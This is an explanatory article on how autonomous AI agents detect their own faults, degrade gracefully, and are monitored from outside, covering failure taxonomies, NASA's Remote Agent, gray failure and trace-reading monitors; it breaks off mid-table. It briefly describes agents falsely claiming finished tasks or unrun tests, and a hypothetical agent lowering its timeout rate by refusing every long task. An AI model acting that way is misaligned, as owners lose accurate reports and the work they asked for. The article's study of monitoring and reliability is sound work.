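# Self-diagnosis and graceful degradation in autonomous AI agents

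## What silent failure, self-diagnosis and graceful degradation mean

An autonomous AI agent is a system in which a language model, or some other controller, chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps, without a person approving each one. Some of these agents run for weeks, sending a briefing every morning or backing up files overnight. During that time, a password can expire, an update can change a program the agent relies on, or a job can fail to start. In self-diagnosis, an agent detects its own failures and identifies their causes. In graceful degradation, it continues after a fault with a reduced but defined service instead of failing entirely. Most of the vocabulary predates language models and comes from engineers of fault-tolerant computers and, later, of large web services.

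*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that ran on a single Mac and sent its owner digests and analyses over chat. Its developers wrote, tested and deployed a new daily analysis job and entered it in the assistant's register of jobs. The job never ran because the last step, adding a line to the computer's timetable of jobs, depended on a person remembering it, and nobody did. Three small bugs then hid the omission. A checking program searched for only one of the two warnings that could have revealed it. The program that installs timetable lines did not check whether the installation had worked, so it could show a green check for a line that the system had rejected. And because the job never ran, it wrote no log that could be searched for errors.

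Jobs that once ran can stop in much the same way. Wu's assistant builds on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. OpenClaw's *Automation troubleshooting* says that a healthy scheduler is enabled and has a future wake time, among other signs. CoClaw's *Cron* (2026), a third-party guide, describes a malfunction in which a job looks enabled and has a valid next-run time but never executes. At the scheduled time, the next-run time moves forward but the run history stays empty. In a variant, jobs run only when the program starts. An owner who looked only at the status display would see nothing wrong, because the gap shows only in the run history, which OpenClaw also tells users to check.

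These are silent failures, meaning that no one who could act on the failure signal receives it in usable form. A failure can be silent even when an error message arrives. Wu's evening digest failed two days in a row, and the owner received the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The cause was an exhausted free quota at a backup model provider, but three layers of software had removed that information before the message reached the owner.

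### The parts of an agent and what breaks in them

In a long-running agent, a model reads text and produces the next action. The harness is the software that runs the model's loop, tools, memory, schedule and retries. Tools are the programs and services through which the agent acts, usually with credentials such as a key or a login. Memory holds what must last between sessions, and the scheduler starts jobs at set times. Wu's assistant had about 40 scheduled jobs, eight model providers with automatic switching between them, a store of more than 1,100 notes, and a filter that limited and repaired the model's tool calls.

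Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that reliability is a property of this whole assembly and that tests of the model alone cannot establish it. A tool whose expected input has changed, or a monitor that reports late, can make the system unreliable even if the model is capable. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, though no single component appears to have failed.

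In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined 385 faults from the issue trackers and merged fixes of 40 open-source agent projects. The table gives a rough idea of where agent systems break, using the paper's main fault groups, some of them combined.

| Part | Examples of faults | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Software environment | Incompatible library versions; a program built for another processor | 87 |
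| Reading of inputs and model output | A parser that expects a different format | 59 |
| Tools, credentials and files | Unsupported arguments; missing credentials; a wrong path | 51 |
| Connection to the model | A wrong model setting; more text than the model can take in | 48 |
| Failure handling | Suppressed errors; recovery code that does not work | 47 |
| Loop, task state and scheduling | Skipped or repeated tasks; a loop that never ends | 38 |
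| User interface | Missing or outdated information on screen | 13 |
| Memory | Wrong timestamps; records that cannot be saved | 8 |

Most of the faults (234) come from frameworks, the toolkits that others use to build agents, and the table includes only faults that somebody noticed and reported. The low figure for memory is therefore weak evidence that memory is safe. An outdated stored fact doesn't cause a crash, so the agent's owner may never report it. The table does show that many of the faults are in ordinary software, unrelated to the model's reasoning.

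### Faults, errors and failures

In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguished between "fault", "error" and "failure", which people use more or less interchangeably in ordinary speech. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time and becomes active only when it produces an error.

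One of Wu's incidents shows the whole chain. A function in the assistant looked for a register file in three places, but the deployment process had put the file somewhere else. The mistaken list of places was the fault. When the function ran on the real machine, it found no register. This left the assistant in a wrong internal state, which was the error. The component then switched to a mode that filtered nothing, and the service was wrong for five days, which was the failure. The component logged the switch, but nobody read the log line. The tests passed throughout because their sample files were in the places the function checked.

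An error does not always become a failure. A repeated attempt or a second source can stop it, or by luck nothing may ever use the wrong value. But when a component does fail, its failure is a new fault for every component that depends on it. Suppose an access key expires and the calendar tool fails, so the agent plans the day from an empty calendar and the owner misses a meeting. Whether the fault is the key, the tool or the planning depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, which is presumably why the definition uses the words "adjudged or hypothesized". A program that diagnoses itself has to make the same judgement, even about parts it may not be able to inspect.

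A service can stop (a crash, or halt), arrive too early or too late (a timing failure), or arrive on time but be wrong (a content failure). Any of these failures is silent if no usable signal gets out. In the older literature, Avižienis and colleagues reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. Their term "unsignaled failure" is closer to what Wu and others now mean by "silent failure". Wu's assistant also once failed silently in the older sense. For 13 hours, the software reduced every reply to an internal token and then deleted the token before sending, so the user received nothing.

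Faults also differ in how long they last. St. Olaf College's *Fault tolerance* gives the usual three types. A transient fault occurs once and does not recur, an intermittent fault vanishes and reappears, and a permanent fault continues until someone repairs the component. The easiest remedy is to try again, but Rutgers' *Fault Tolerance* points out that this helps only with transient and intermittent faults, not permanent ones.

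Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, conjectured that most faults in production software are transient, so resetting the program and repeating the operation will usually work. He reasoned that reviews, testing and months or years of use have already removed the bugs that fail every time. It is doubtful how far this applies to agents, whose surroundings keep changing. Shah and colleagues traced 21.9 percent of the faults they studied to dependency drift, in which outside software changes and the agent's code does not keep up. Retrying will not fix most of those. They traced another 28.0 percent to data in the wrong format. Retrying may fix some of these, since a model may get the format right the second time.

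The pattern of failures can mislead a diagnosis. One program in Wu's assistant read the model's output by line position, and the model occasionally left out a line, so a permanent flaw garbled messages only some of the time. Spontaneous recovery can also mislead, because any remedy tried just before it would seem to have worked. *Scheduled trigger stops firing silently, survives every documented remediation* describes a trigger in an ordinary app, with no AI agent, that should have fired every five minutes. It stopped without an error or a log line, four documented remedies did nothing, and about 36 hours later it started again on its own.

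### Terms for monitoring, response and obligation

Self-diagnosis starts from health signals, the measurements people or programs use to judge whether an agent is working. A common one is the heartbeat, a periodic "I am alive" message. In Gray's recipe for fault-tolerant hardware, each module either sends these messages, signals its own failure, or keeps resetting a watchdog timer, which raises the alarm if it runs out. A heartbeat shows only that a process is running, so checking that it gets anything done requires other signals, such as a completed job or a test task with a known answer. Monitors can also fail. A watchdog program in Wu's assistant stayed down for seven days because nothing was checking on it. Fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose to see how a system responds, can test whether such monitors work.

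Once an agent or its operator has detected a fault, the simplest response is to stop. Gray's fail-fast module either functions correctly or detects the fault, signals failure and stops operating. A fallback is a second way of doing a task when the first fails, such as using another model provider. Graceful degradation can include fallbacks, but it describes the service as a whole. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* applies the term to services under heavy load, and Google's *Handling Overload* gives examples such as searching only a small part of the collection or answering from a local copy that may be out of date. An agent's service may also degrade because it has lost a tool. A morning briefing that leaves out its calendar section and explains why is a degraded service in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues, who have the system signal its reduced mode to the user. Wu's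 assistant fell back to an unfiltered mode, but nobody noticed any signal that it had done so.

Service-level practice offers a way to measure all this. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines a service level indicator (SLI) as a precise quantitative measure of some aspect of the service. For an agent, it might be the share of scheduled jobs that finish correctly and on time. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator, such as 99 percent over 30 days, and the error budget is the amount of failure the objective allows, here one job in a hundred. Google recommends measuring some things on the user's side, because a server can respond quickly while the page in the browser remains unusable. Similarly, Nous Research's *Cron troubleshooting*, written for its Hermes agent, includes an entry for a job that runs but delivers nothing, which would be counted as a success if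 the indicator measured only runs.

Admission control is a rule that accepts, delays or refuses new work according to current capacity and obligations. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends that overloaded services first return worse but reasonable results, then turn some requests away if even those take too many resources. A commitment is an agent's obligation to a particular party to do a particular thing, usually by a particular time. An objective concerns a share of all jobs, so an agent can meet a monthly target of 99 percent and still break a commitment to file someone's tax return.

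False success is a claim that a task is complete when the state of the environment shows otherwise. For example, an agent says it sent an email, but the mail server has no record of one. Overclaiming is reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, such as tests it never ran.

### Scoring an agent's forecasts

An agent that could predict which jobs it will finish could warn people early or decline the hopeless ones. Researchers score such predictions on calibration and ranking. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the jobs to which it gives an 80 percent chance of success should succeed. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half.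 A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Take ten jobs, of which six finish and four fail, and three agents that each state a probability of success beforehand.

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every job | Yes | 0.5 |
| 80% for five jobs, of which four finish; 40% for the other five, of which two finish | Yes | 0.71 |
| 99% for the six that finish; 95% for the four that fail | No | 1 |

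Pairing each of the six finished jobs with each of the four failed ones gives 24 pairs. In the middle row, the finished job has the higher forecast in 12 pairs and the lower in 2, and the two forecasts are equal in 10. Counting each tie as half gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71. The agent in the top row is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one job from another. The agent in the bottom row ranks the jobs perfectly but expects nearly all ten to succeed. Its forecasts would be good enough for deciding which jobs a person should look at first, but a poor basis for promising a delivery date.

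### Four questions that divide people

Some people think an agent should judge its own health, monitoring and repairing itself. Others would leave that judgment to an outside observer, either a separate program or the user. They point to gray failure, in which a component degrades while its failure detector reports that it is healthy.

A second dispute is over whether an agent should continue or stop after a fault. Supporters of graceful degradation want it to keep a defined part of its service going, while supporters of fail-fast design want it to stop immediately and visibly. In *Fail Fast Is Failing… Fast!*, Helland describes fail-fast as the main approach to fault tolerance for over 40 years, and thinks cloud computing is making it harder to sustain.

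Views also differ on when an agent should refuse new work. On the service-level view, an agent that has used up the error budget its target allows takes on nothing more until its service recovers. Others would have the agent refuse work only when it lacks capacity, or accept nearly everything and deliver some of it late or in reduced form.

The last question is what an agent owes on work it has already accepted. If accepted work is a commitment, an agent that cannot finish must at least notify the other party, and perhaps offer a new date or release them from the arrangement. If accepted work is just part of the system's load, a system under strain may delay or drop it, provided overall performance stays within its target.

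## The case for agents that monitor and repair themselves

An agent usually encounters its own faults before anyone else does. When a tool call fails, the harness has the full error text, the arguments the model sent and the task they were for. Much of that can be lost before a message reaches the owner. The owner of Wu's assistant, for example, received "Bad Gateway" when the actual problem was an exhausted quota. An agent can also respond within seconds. Many of its jobs run overnight, when faults would otherwise usually go unrepaired until morning, so even an agent with limited repair skills would be an improvement.

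Another argument concerns scale, and IBM made it long before language-model agents existed. In October 2001 the company released a manifesto warning that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described IBM's proposed remedy of systems that manage themselves according to goals that an administrator sets. IBM took the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention.

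Kephart and Chess divide self-management into configuration, optimization, healing and protection. Healing means detecting, diagnosing and repairing faults, while optimization means constantly looking for ways to run better, even when nothing is broken. In their main example, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules, and minutes later its tests find faulty output in three of them. The system immediately reverts to the old version. A diagnostic program then uses the log files and a map of module dependencies to infer which of the three caused the fault, and sends a report to a human developer. The automatic repair in this example is only a rollback, but if a known patch existed, the system would install it and test again. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Automated functions would first collect information, then suggest actions, and later make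 lower-level decisions themselves.

### The control loop and an expired login

In this design, a manager program monitors each component, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge. Suppose an agent sends its owner a briefing at seven every morning, and its calendar login expired overnight. The store already records when each login expires, when each tool last worked, which jobs depend on it and which repairs the owner has approved.

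At six, during the monitoring step, the agent detects that its calendar requests are failing with the error "401 Unauthorized" while its email and weather requests succeed. In the analysis step, it considers an outage, a withdrawn permission and an expired login. An expired login fits best, because an outage would more likely produce a timeout or a server error, and the store lists yesterday as the login's expiry date. The store also shows that the briefing and a meeting reminder both need the calendar.

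Retrying won't fix an expired login, so the next step depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the owner has approved automatic renewal and the calendar service supports it, the agent renews the login. If not, it asks the owner to log in and sends the briefing with a note explaining why the calendar section is missing. After a renewal, the agent should check that it can read an event it knows is in the calendar. If the new login has narrower permissions, the service might return an empty list without any error, and the briefing would then wrongly show a free day. The agent also records the new expiry date so that next time it can renew the login before it lapses.

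### How Remote Agent diagnosed a spacecraft

The analysis step is the hard one, and NASA tested an ambitious version of it in May 1999. Remote Agent was a set of programs that took control of Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October. Engineers gave it goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, instead of a timed list of commands. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive turned the schedule into commands, and a component called Livingstone diagnosed faults. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that engineers could not communicate with the spacecraft while it turned its camera towards asteroids, which was a good reason to have it handle problems on its own.

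*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains how Livingstone worked. Livingstone held a model of the spacecraft's components, the modes each could be in (working or failed in some way), and the sensor readings each mode should produce. It tracked every command from the executive and predicted the next state of the hardware. If the readings disagreed with the prediction, it looked for other combinations of modes that were consistent with the readings and chose the most likely one. The advantage of this approach, called model-based diagnosis, is that programmers describe how the parts behave and don't have to write a separate rule for every failure.

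For example, suppose the executive sends a command to turn on the camera. A switch sensor and a current sensor should then both indicate that the camera is on. If neither reading changes, a switch that failed to move would explain both. If current is flowing but the switch sensor still reads "off", a broken switch sensor is the better explanation, since a camera without power would draw no current.

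The executive then requested a remedy from Livingstone, which searched the same model for the state that met the executive's requirements and took the least effort to reach from the faulty one. Livingstone returned the first action, which might be to reset a device, repeat a command or switch to backup hardware. If every remedy failed, Livingstone reported the camera as unusable. The executive then dropped the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft in standby mode and requested a new plan from the planner that did as much as possible without the camera.

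The engineers simulated the failures in flight, but they appeared real to Remote Agent. When the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on, the planner produced a new plan that left the camera running. When a sensor failed, Remote Agent correctly traced the fault to the sensor rather than the device it measured. In the trade press, McHale quotes Marc Rayman of the mission team comparing this to working out whether a car's warning light means a bad engine or a bad light sensor. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, from JPL, the laboratory that ran the mission, reports that Remote Agent also detected a thruster stuck off and switched to another set of thrusters.

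A real failure stopped the experiment. About 20 hours into a two-day run, Nayak and colleagues noticed that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting as planned. Plan execution was blocked, yet data from the spacecraft indicated that Remote Agent was "otherwise healthy". The team gathered information and ended the run with about 70 percent of the objectives met. Two threads (parts of the executive running side by side) had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. This required an unlikely order of events, which had not occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground. Overnight, the engineers prepared a patch and a new six-hour run. Mission managers accepted the run but refused the patch as insufficiently tested, and the second run met the remaining objectives.

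Livingstone explained anomalies as failures of the spacecraft's hardware, so a deadlock in the executive was outside its model, and people had to find it. The 100 percent also refers to a list of things to demonstrate, with a few faults the team had chosen in advance, so it doesn't measure how often Livingstone would catch an unexpected fault. NASA continued with the approach. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*, a Space.com article, reports encouraging results from a more powerful version of Livingstone on simulated faults aboard the Earth Observing-1 satellite.

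### Health signals a language-model agent can compute

A language-model agent usually has no comparable model of the websites and programs it depends on, many of which change without notice. Its predictions have to be cruder, such as that a job will take about the usual time and cost about the usual amount. It can still compute several signals from its own records.

| Signal | How the agent computes it | What it can miss |
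|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Writes the time to a file every minute | A process that is running but stuck |
| Job completion | Compares the timetable with the record of finished jobs | A job that finished with a wrong result, or that nobody put in the timetable |
| Timeout rate | Divides the sessions that hit their time limit by all sessions | Why they ran out of time |
| Cost per task | Divides spending on models and tools by the number of finished tasks | A cheap failure, such as giving up early |
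| Test task with a known answer | Reads a planted file or calendar event and compares the result | Any fault that the test doesn't touch |

Comparing two periods shows whether a problem is getting worse. *When Your Agent Has a Health Problem It Doesn't Know About* (Bob, 2026) is a first-person anecdote about one installation, by an autonomous agent that runs on the gptme framework. It describes more than 200 sessions a day across several model services. Work was getting done and everything looked fine, but some sessions were hitting their time limit and leaving work half finished, and the supervising program then scheduled the next session as usual.

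Over seven days, 8.3 percent of all sessions timed out, but over the last 24 hours 19 percent did. If the number of sessions was about the same each day, the rate had roughly tripled from about 6.5 percent on the other six days. One service, GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's Codex, timed out in 21 percent of its sessions over the week and 34 percent over the last day. The weekly rate alone would have hidden much of the increase, but a daily rate alone can vary widely when a service handles only a few sessions.

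Bob's remedy was a script that runs every hour and compares the rates with fixed limits. If more than 25 percent of a service's sessions time out in a day, the script writes a note advising against new work on that service, and the harness inserts the note at the start of the next session. Each warning can recur at most once every six hours, to keep the number of notes down. The overall limit was 20 percent, so the overall rate of 19 percent would not have set off a warning, and only the breakdown by service revealed the problem. Bob gives no timeout rates from after the change, so the account shows that an agent can have such a loop, but not that the loop helped. Bob also points out that the figures don't identify which tasks time out, and that a service with more timeouts may be getting harder work.

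If the agent stops using a bad service altogether, it gets no new data about that service and after 24 hours has no recent rate for it, a side effect the post doesn't discuss. The agent would need to send an occasional test task to find out whether the service has recovered.

### From a finding to a repair

Some repairs need no reasoning. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose tools form a network of possible routes to a goal, each with a weight. When a tool fails, the software sets the weight of every route through it to infinity and recalculates the lowest-weight path, which takes less than a millisecond. It consults the language model only if no path is left, to decide how to scale down the goal.

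Other repairs depend on what caused the failure. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that retrying blindly does not diagnose the failure, and that a model reflecting on its own failure often lacks the evidence to avoid repeating it. The system diagnoses a run after it fails and uses the diagnosis to guide the next attempt.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, measured what diagnosis adds. Their software assigns each failure to a class with its own remedies: wait and retry after a timeout, rewrite the arguments after a format error, or fetch out-of-date data again. It then checks the result. After a fixed number of attempts, it reduces the service, calls for help or stops. They tested it on 100 synthetic tasks with injected faults and compared it with one system that only retried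 and another that replanned from scratch. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system completed.

| Method | 1 repair attempt allowed | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose, then repair | 94.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Replan from scratch | 88.2 | 94.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| Retry only | 85.3 | 93.8 | 96.7 | 99.2 |

In this experiment, diagnosis mostly reduces the number of attempts needed, and its advantage almost disappears when the system gets five attempts. That may understate its value, because the experiment draws faults partly according to the attempt number, so even a fault like a changed data format can vanish on a retry. In real use, an expired login would still be expired on the fifth attempt. The experiment may also overstate the value of diagnosis, because Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote their remedies for the same kinds of fault that they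 injected, and real faults won't be limited to those kinds.

This experiment simulated both the tools and the agent's behaviour. In a smaller trial with a real model, all three methods completed every task, so the trial couldn't show which was best.

A further experiment replaced some correct tool outputs with wrong but plausible ones. Without its final check, the self-healing system returned wrong answers undetected in 17.6 percent of cases, compared with 15.2 percent for a fixed workflow with no recovery. With the check, the figure fell to zero. The repair mechanism did not help against errors that triggered no alert, and a real check is unlikely to catch all of them.

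### When the diagnosing part shares the fault

All this assumes that the agent notices something is wrong, which experiments on agents with broken tools can test. A more basic objection is that the part that looks for the fault may have the same fault. Remote Agent is an example. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues examined part of the executive in 1997, two years before the flight. They used a model checker, a program that works through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. They found five errors, one of them in a background program meant to notice when the spacecraft no longer had the properties that running tasks relied on.

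This background program checked for problems and, if it found none, went to sleep until the next signal. If a problem arose after the check but before the program was asleep, it missed the signal and stayed asleep. The deadlock in flight had the same form, in a different part of the code, and more than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed it. The code that did the work and the code that monitored it therefore contained the same mistake, presumably because the people who wrote them had similar habits.

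When a language-model agent diagnoses itself, the same fault can affect both its work and its diagnosis. If its model provider cuts it off, it has no model to diagnose the problem with, and a model that misreads a date during a task may well misread it again while checking. Bob's monitoring sessions, which looked after code changes and automated tests, had timed out 29 percent of the time over the last day. A query that counted how often the agent got stuck in loops took 40 to 60 seconds and sometimes timed out too.

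One reply is to keep the model out of detection. Bob's hourly script only counts records in a database, so it keeps working when a model service fails. Another is that many faults don't affect the part of the agent that diagnoses them. Shah and colleagues found many of the faults they studied in software libraries, credentials and the handling of data formats, and a working model can still investigate a broken calendar tool. Neither reply helps when the whole agent is down. An external watchdog then has to raise the alarm, which people who favour self-repair can accept.

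### When self-repair makes things worse

A repair can also do damage. If a payment request times out after the bank has processed it, a retry may pay the bill twice. Suresh Babu and Agrawal want more cautious recovery for purchases, account changes and anything else that can't be undone, possibly with a person's confirmation. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025) proposes that software should switch models, replace tools or reset components automatically when confidence is high. That is sensible if the confidence is justified, but a system can also assign high confidence to a wrong diagnosis.

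Kephart and Chess themselves warned that self-managing systems would magnify the consequences of any mistake people made in setting the systems' goals. An agent told to reduce its timeout rate, for example, could do so by refusing every long task. They also warned that systems could become unstable when many agents adapt to one another at once. If a hundred agents all switch from a slow model service to the same alternative, they may overload it.

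In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) at Massachusetts General Hospital observed instability in a single system, Pythia, which uses a language model to detect symptoms in doctors' notes and repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. Pythia already has a form of self-monitoring and rollback. After each round, some of its agents explain the errors and others revise the instructions to prevent them. If the score has dropped, Pythia returns to the previous instructions and treats the failed ones as an example to avoid.

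The researchers used 400 notes, half for development and half for validation. They ran seven rounds for each of three symptoms with Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of true cases found (1 is perfect). They also tried adding a guiding agent that told Pythia to try another direction when a round brought no improvement. All scores below are from the validation notes.

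| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, first round | F1, seventh round | Best F1, any round | F1 with guiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

All three scores fell between the first round and the last. For brain fog, the share of true cases that Pythia found swung between all and none. In the third and sixth rounds it found none, but its accuracy was still 95 to 97 percent because nearly all the notes were negative. An agent that used accuracy as its health signal would have concluded that it was doing well.

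Cagan and colleagues describe the decline as worse for rarer symptoms, but the losses (64, 17 and 45 percent, from rarest to most common) don't follow that order. The brain fog figures also rest on very few cases. Three percent of 200 notes is about six, so one missed case changes the share found by about 17 percentage points. This is probably why Pythia's rollback didn't help. With about six positive examples in the development notes, there was hardly any way to distinguish a better version from one that scored well by chance. The same problem affected the guiding agent, which produced the best brain fog score on the development notes, 0.47, but found nothing useful in the validation notes. A stronger model might write better revisions, but there would still be only about six cases to test them on.

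A selector agent did prevent the collapse. It let all seven rounds finish, then picked the version with the best development score. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws a general lesson from this: "Let it run, then pick the best outcome." But the selector picked the first round for all three symptoms, which meant discarding six rounds of self-improvement. A deployed agent also can't follow the advice literally, because it would be taking real actions, such as sending emails, during the bad rounds.

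The study concerns optimization, and it does less to weaken the case for self-healing. An agent that renews an expired login can check with a single request whether the repair worked, whereas Pythia had no reliable way to measure what it was adjusting. Remote Agent's engineers were wary even of ordinary bug fixes, because each one changed a system they had already tested. Their review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10, and often preferred to fly with a known bug and plan the experiment around it. An agent that changes its own code overnight gets no such review unless its owner arranges one. The owner could instead restrict the agent to repairs that it can test and undo.

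## The case for judging an agent's health from outside

An agent that tests its own repairs is still judging its own work. Proponents of outside checks argue that a system's report about itself is the signal most likely to fail along with the system. For example, if an agent loses its chat connection, its log may list a briefing as sent every morning while the owner receives nothing. They would rather measure health from the user's side, by checking whether the briefing arrived and was correct.

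### Gray failure

Engineers on Microsoft's Azure cloud ran into this problem in systems that had plenty of redundant components and automatic recovery. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) report in *Gray Failure*, from experience and without giving a count, that subtle faults of this kind cause most cloud incidents.

Huang and colleagues model a system and the apps that use it, which may be programs or people. Inside the system, an observer gathers information about its health and a reactor makes repairs. A gray failure occurs when at least one app detects that the system is unhealthy while the observer registers it as healthy. The researchers call this gap differential observability. The reactor depends on the observer, so it doesn't repair the problem affecting users.

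In one of the paper's cases, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) developed severe network trouble. A remote program called the compute manager was supposed to detect such problems through heartbeats. The virtual machine sent these through a helper program on the same physical computer, without using its own external network. The heartbeats therefore kept arriving, the manager recorded the machine as healthy, and no recovery began until the customer complained. In the incident that the paper plots, the manager recorded the machine as down only when the customer rebooted it.

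A gray failure can also make automatic repair destructive. An Azure data server ran short of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the storage manager, which kept sending data to the server. The server crashed, rebooted and crashed again until a failure detector took it out of service. This increased the load on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way. Errors had risen on virtual machines that used the storage before the storage service detected anything, so a monitor on the users' side could have given an earlier warning.

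### Why a slow agent looks like a dead one

An outside observer has a limit of its own, because it must infer the agent's state from messages, and silence is ambiguous. In 1996, Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, analysed detectors that keep a list of the processes they suspect of having crashed. They judge a detector by two properties:

- **Completeness** concerns missed crashes. In the strong form, every working process eventually and permanently suspects every process that crashes. In the weak form, at least one working process does.
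- **Accuracy** concerns false suspicions. In the strong form, no process comes under suspicion before it crashes. In the "eventual" strong form, false suspicions of working processes stop after some time.

Completeness alone is worthless, since a detector that suspects everything achieves it. A detector that suspects nothing is perfectly accurate and equally useless.

Suppose an agent sends "I am alive" every minute, and a watcher suspects a crash after five minutes of silence. The last message arrives at 2:00. The agent's computer may have lost power a moment later, or the agent may be so busy that its next message will arrive at 2:07. The watcher has received the same messages in both cases, so at 2:05 it suspects a crash in both, and it is wrong if the agent is only slow. Waiting ten minutes would avoid this mistake, but a twelve-minute gap between messages would cause it again. If delays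 have no upper limit, any finite timeout can produce a false suspicion, and a watcher with no timeout never detects a crash.

Chandra and Toueg describe a practical compromise in which the watcher stops suspecting a process when a message arrives from it, and lengthens the timeout for that process. In many real systems the false suspicions eventually stop, at least for long enough to get work done. However, the longer timeout delays detection of the next real crash.

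Heartbeats are hard to design for language-model agents because one step may take two seconds and the next twenty minutes. If the main loop sends the heartbeat, a long step looks like a crash. If a separate thread sends it, the agent looks healthy even when its main loop is stuck, a problem known as gray failure.

A false suspicion can cause damage too. If a supervisor mistakes a slow agent for a failed one and starts a second copy, both copies may send the same email. Chandra and Toueg mention the Isis system, which forces a wrongly suspected process to crash, making the suspicion true. A supervisor could likewise stop the old copy, or cancel its credentials, before starting a new one.

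### Watchdogs, absence alarms, probes and state checks

A watchdog timer needs no information about the agent's tasks, but it must run on something that doesn't fail with the agent. A timer on the agent's laptop stops when the laptop loses power.

An absence alarm applies the same idea to single jobs. Each job sends a message to a separate service when it finishes, and the service alerts the owner if, say, no message has arrived from the seven o'clock briefing by 7:15. Nobody has to foresee how the job might fail, but someone has to list the expected messages, and the alarm covers only the jobs on that list. An alarm based on the computer's timetable would have missed Wu's unscheduled analysis job, while one based on the assistant's register of jobs would have gone off on the first day.

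A probe submits a small task with a known answer by the same route as a real request. For example, a program could ask the agent over chat about a planted calendar event. This tests the chat connection, the model, the calendar login and the delivery of the reply together. A probe like this would have revealed that Wu's assistant was deleting its own replies, which it did for 13 hours.

Where a probe runs from also matters. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) points out that a service can pass probes from inside its data centre while users spend an hour failing to get through an overloaded firewall. Huang and colleagues recommend probes that approximate what apps experience, but warn that too many can add load to a system that is already struggling. An agent's probes also use model calls, and they must not buy or send anything real.

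A state check inspects the result of an agent's work instead of relying on the agent's account. After a nightly backup, for example, a program can confirm that the file exists, dates from last night and opens. This also exposes agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. However, someone must specify the right result in advance, which is easy for a backup and hard for a market analysis.

### Monitors that read the trace

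These mechanisms mostly detect a failure after it has happened. In 2026, several research groups tested whether monitors could predict failure in time to act by reading an agent's trace, the running record of its messages, tool calls and results.

Visible evidence of failure tends to come late. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three language models rated each turn of failed dialogues and agent runs from five benchmarks. The models rated only 5 to 11 percent of turns as highly relevant to the failure, and the first such turn came, on average, 59 to 84 percent of the way through. The paper's monitor is a small network that learns from final outcomes which turns matter.

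Signs of failure can appear inside the model before they appear in its behaviour. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations and stopped a run if its failure score exceeded a threshold at any of the first six steps. In most of their tests, these scores were informative within the first two steps, whereas scores from visible behaviour started barely above chance and became useful only around the third or fourth. With thresholds meant to spare 95 percent of successful runs, stopping early saved 42 percent of one shopping agent's generated tokens using activations and 10 percent using behaviour. Observers of commercial models, however, usually have no access to activations.

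The other monitors use only the recorded steps. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on finished runs to estimate the risk that a run will fail, either soon or at all. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to read the run so far and, after each step, either let it continue or identify the mistake that will make the run fail. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) needs no examples of failure. It learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's features and raises an alarm when the sum of its prediction errors gets too high. Dubey compared it with fixed checks that recalculate the agent's stated total from the tool results and confirm that the agent made every required call.

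| Monitor | Tasks | Detection | False alarms | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Crafting game, online shopping | Saves 25–60% of tokens | Target: stops 10% of successful runs | One reading of activations per step |
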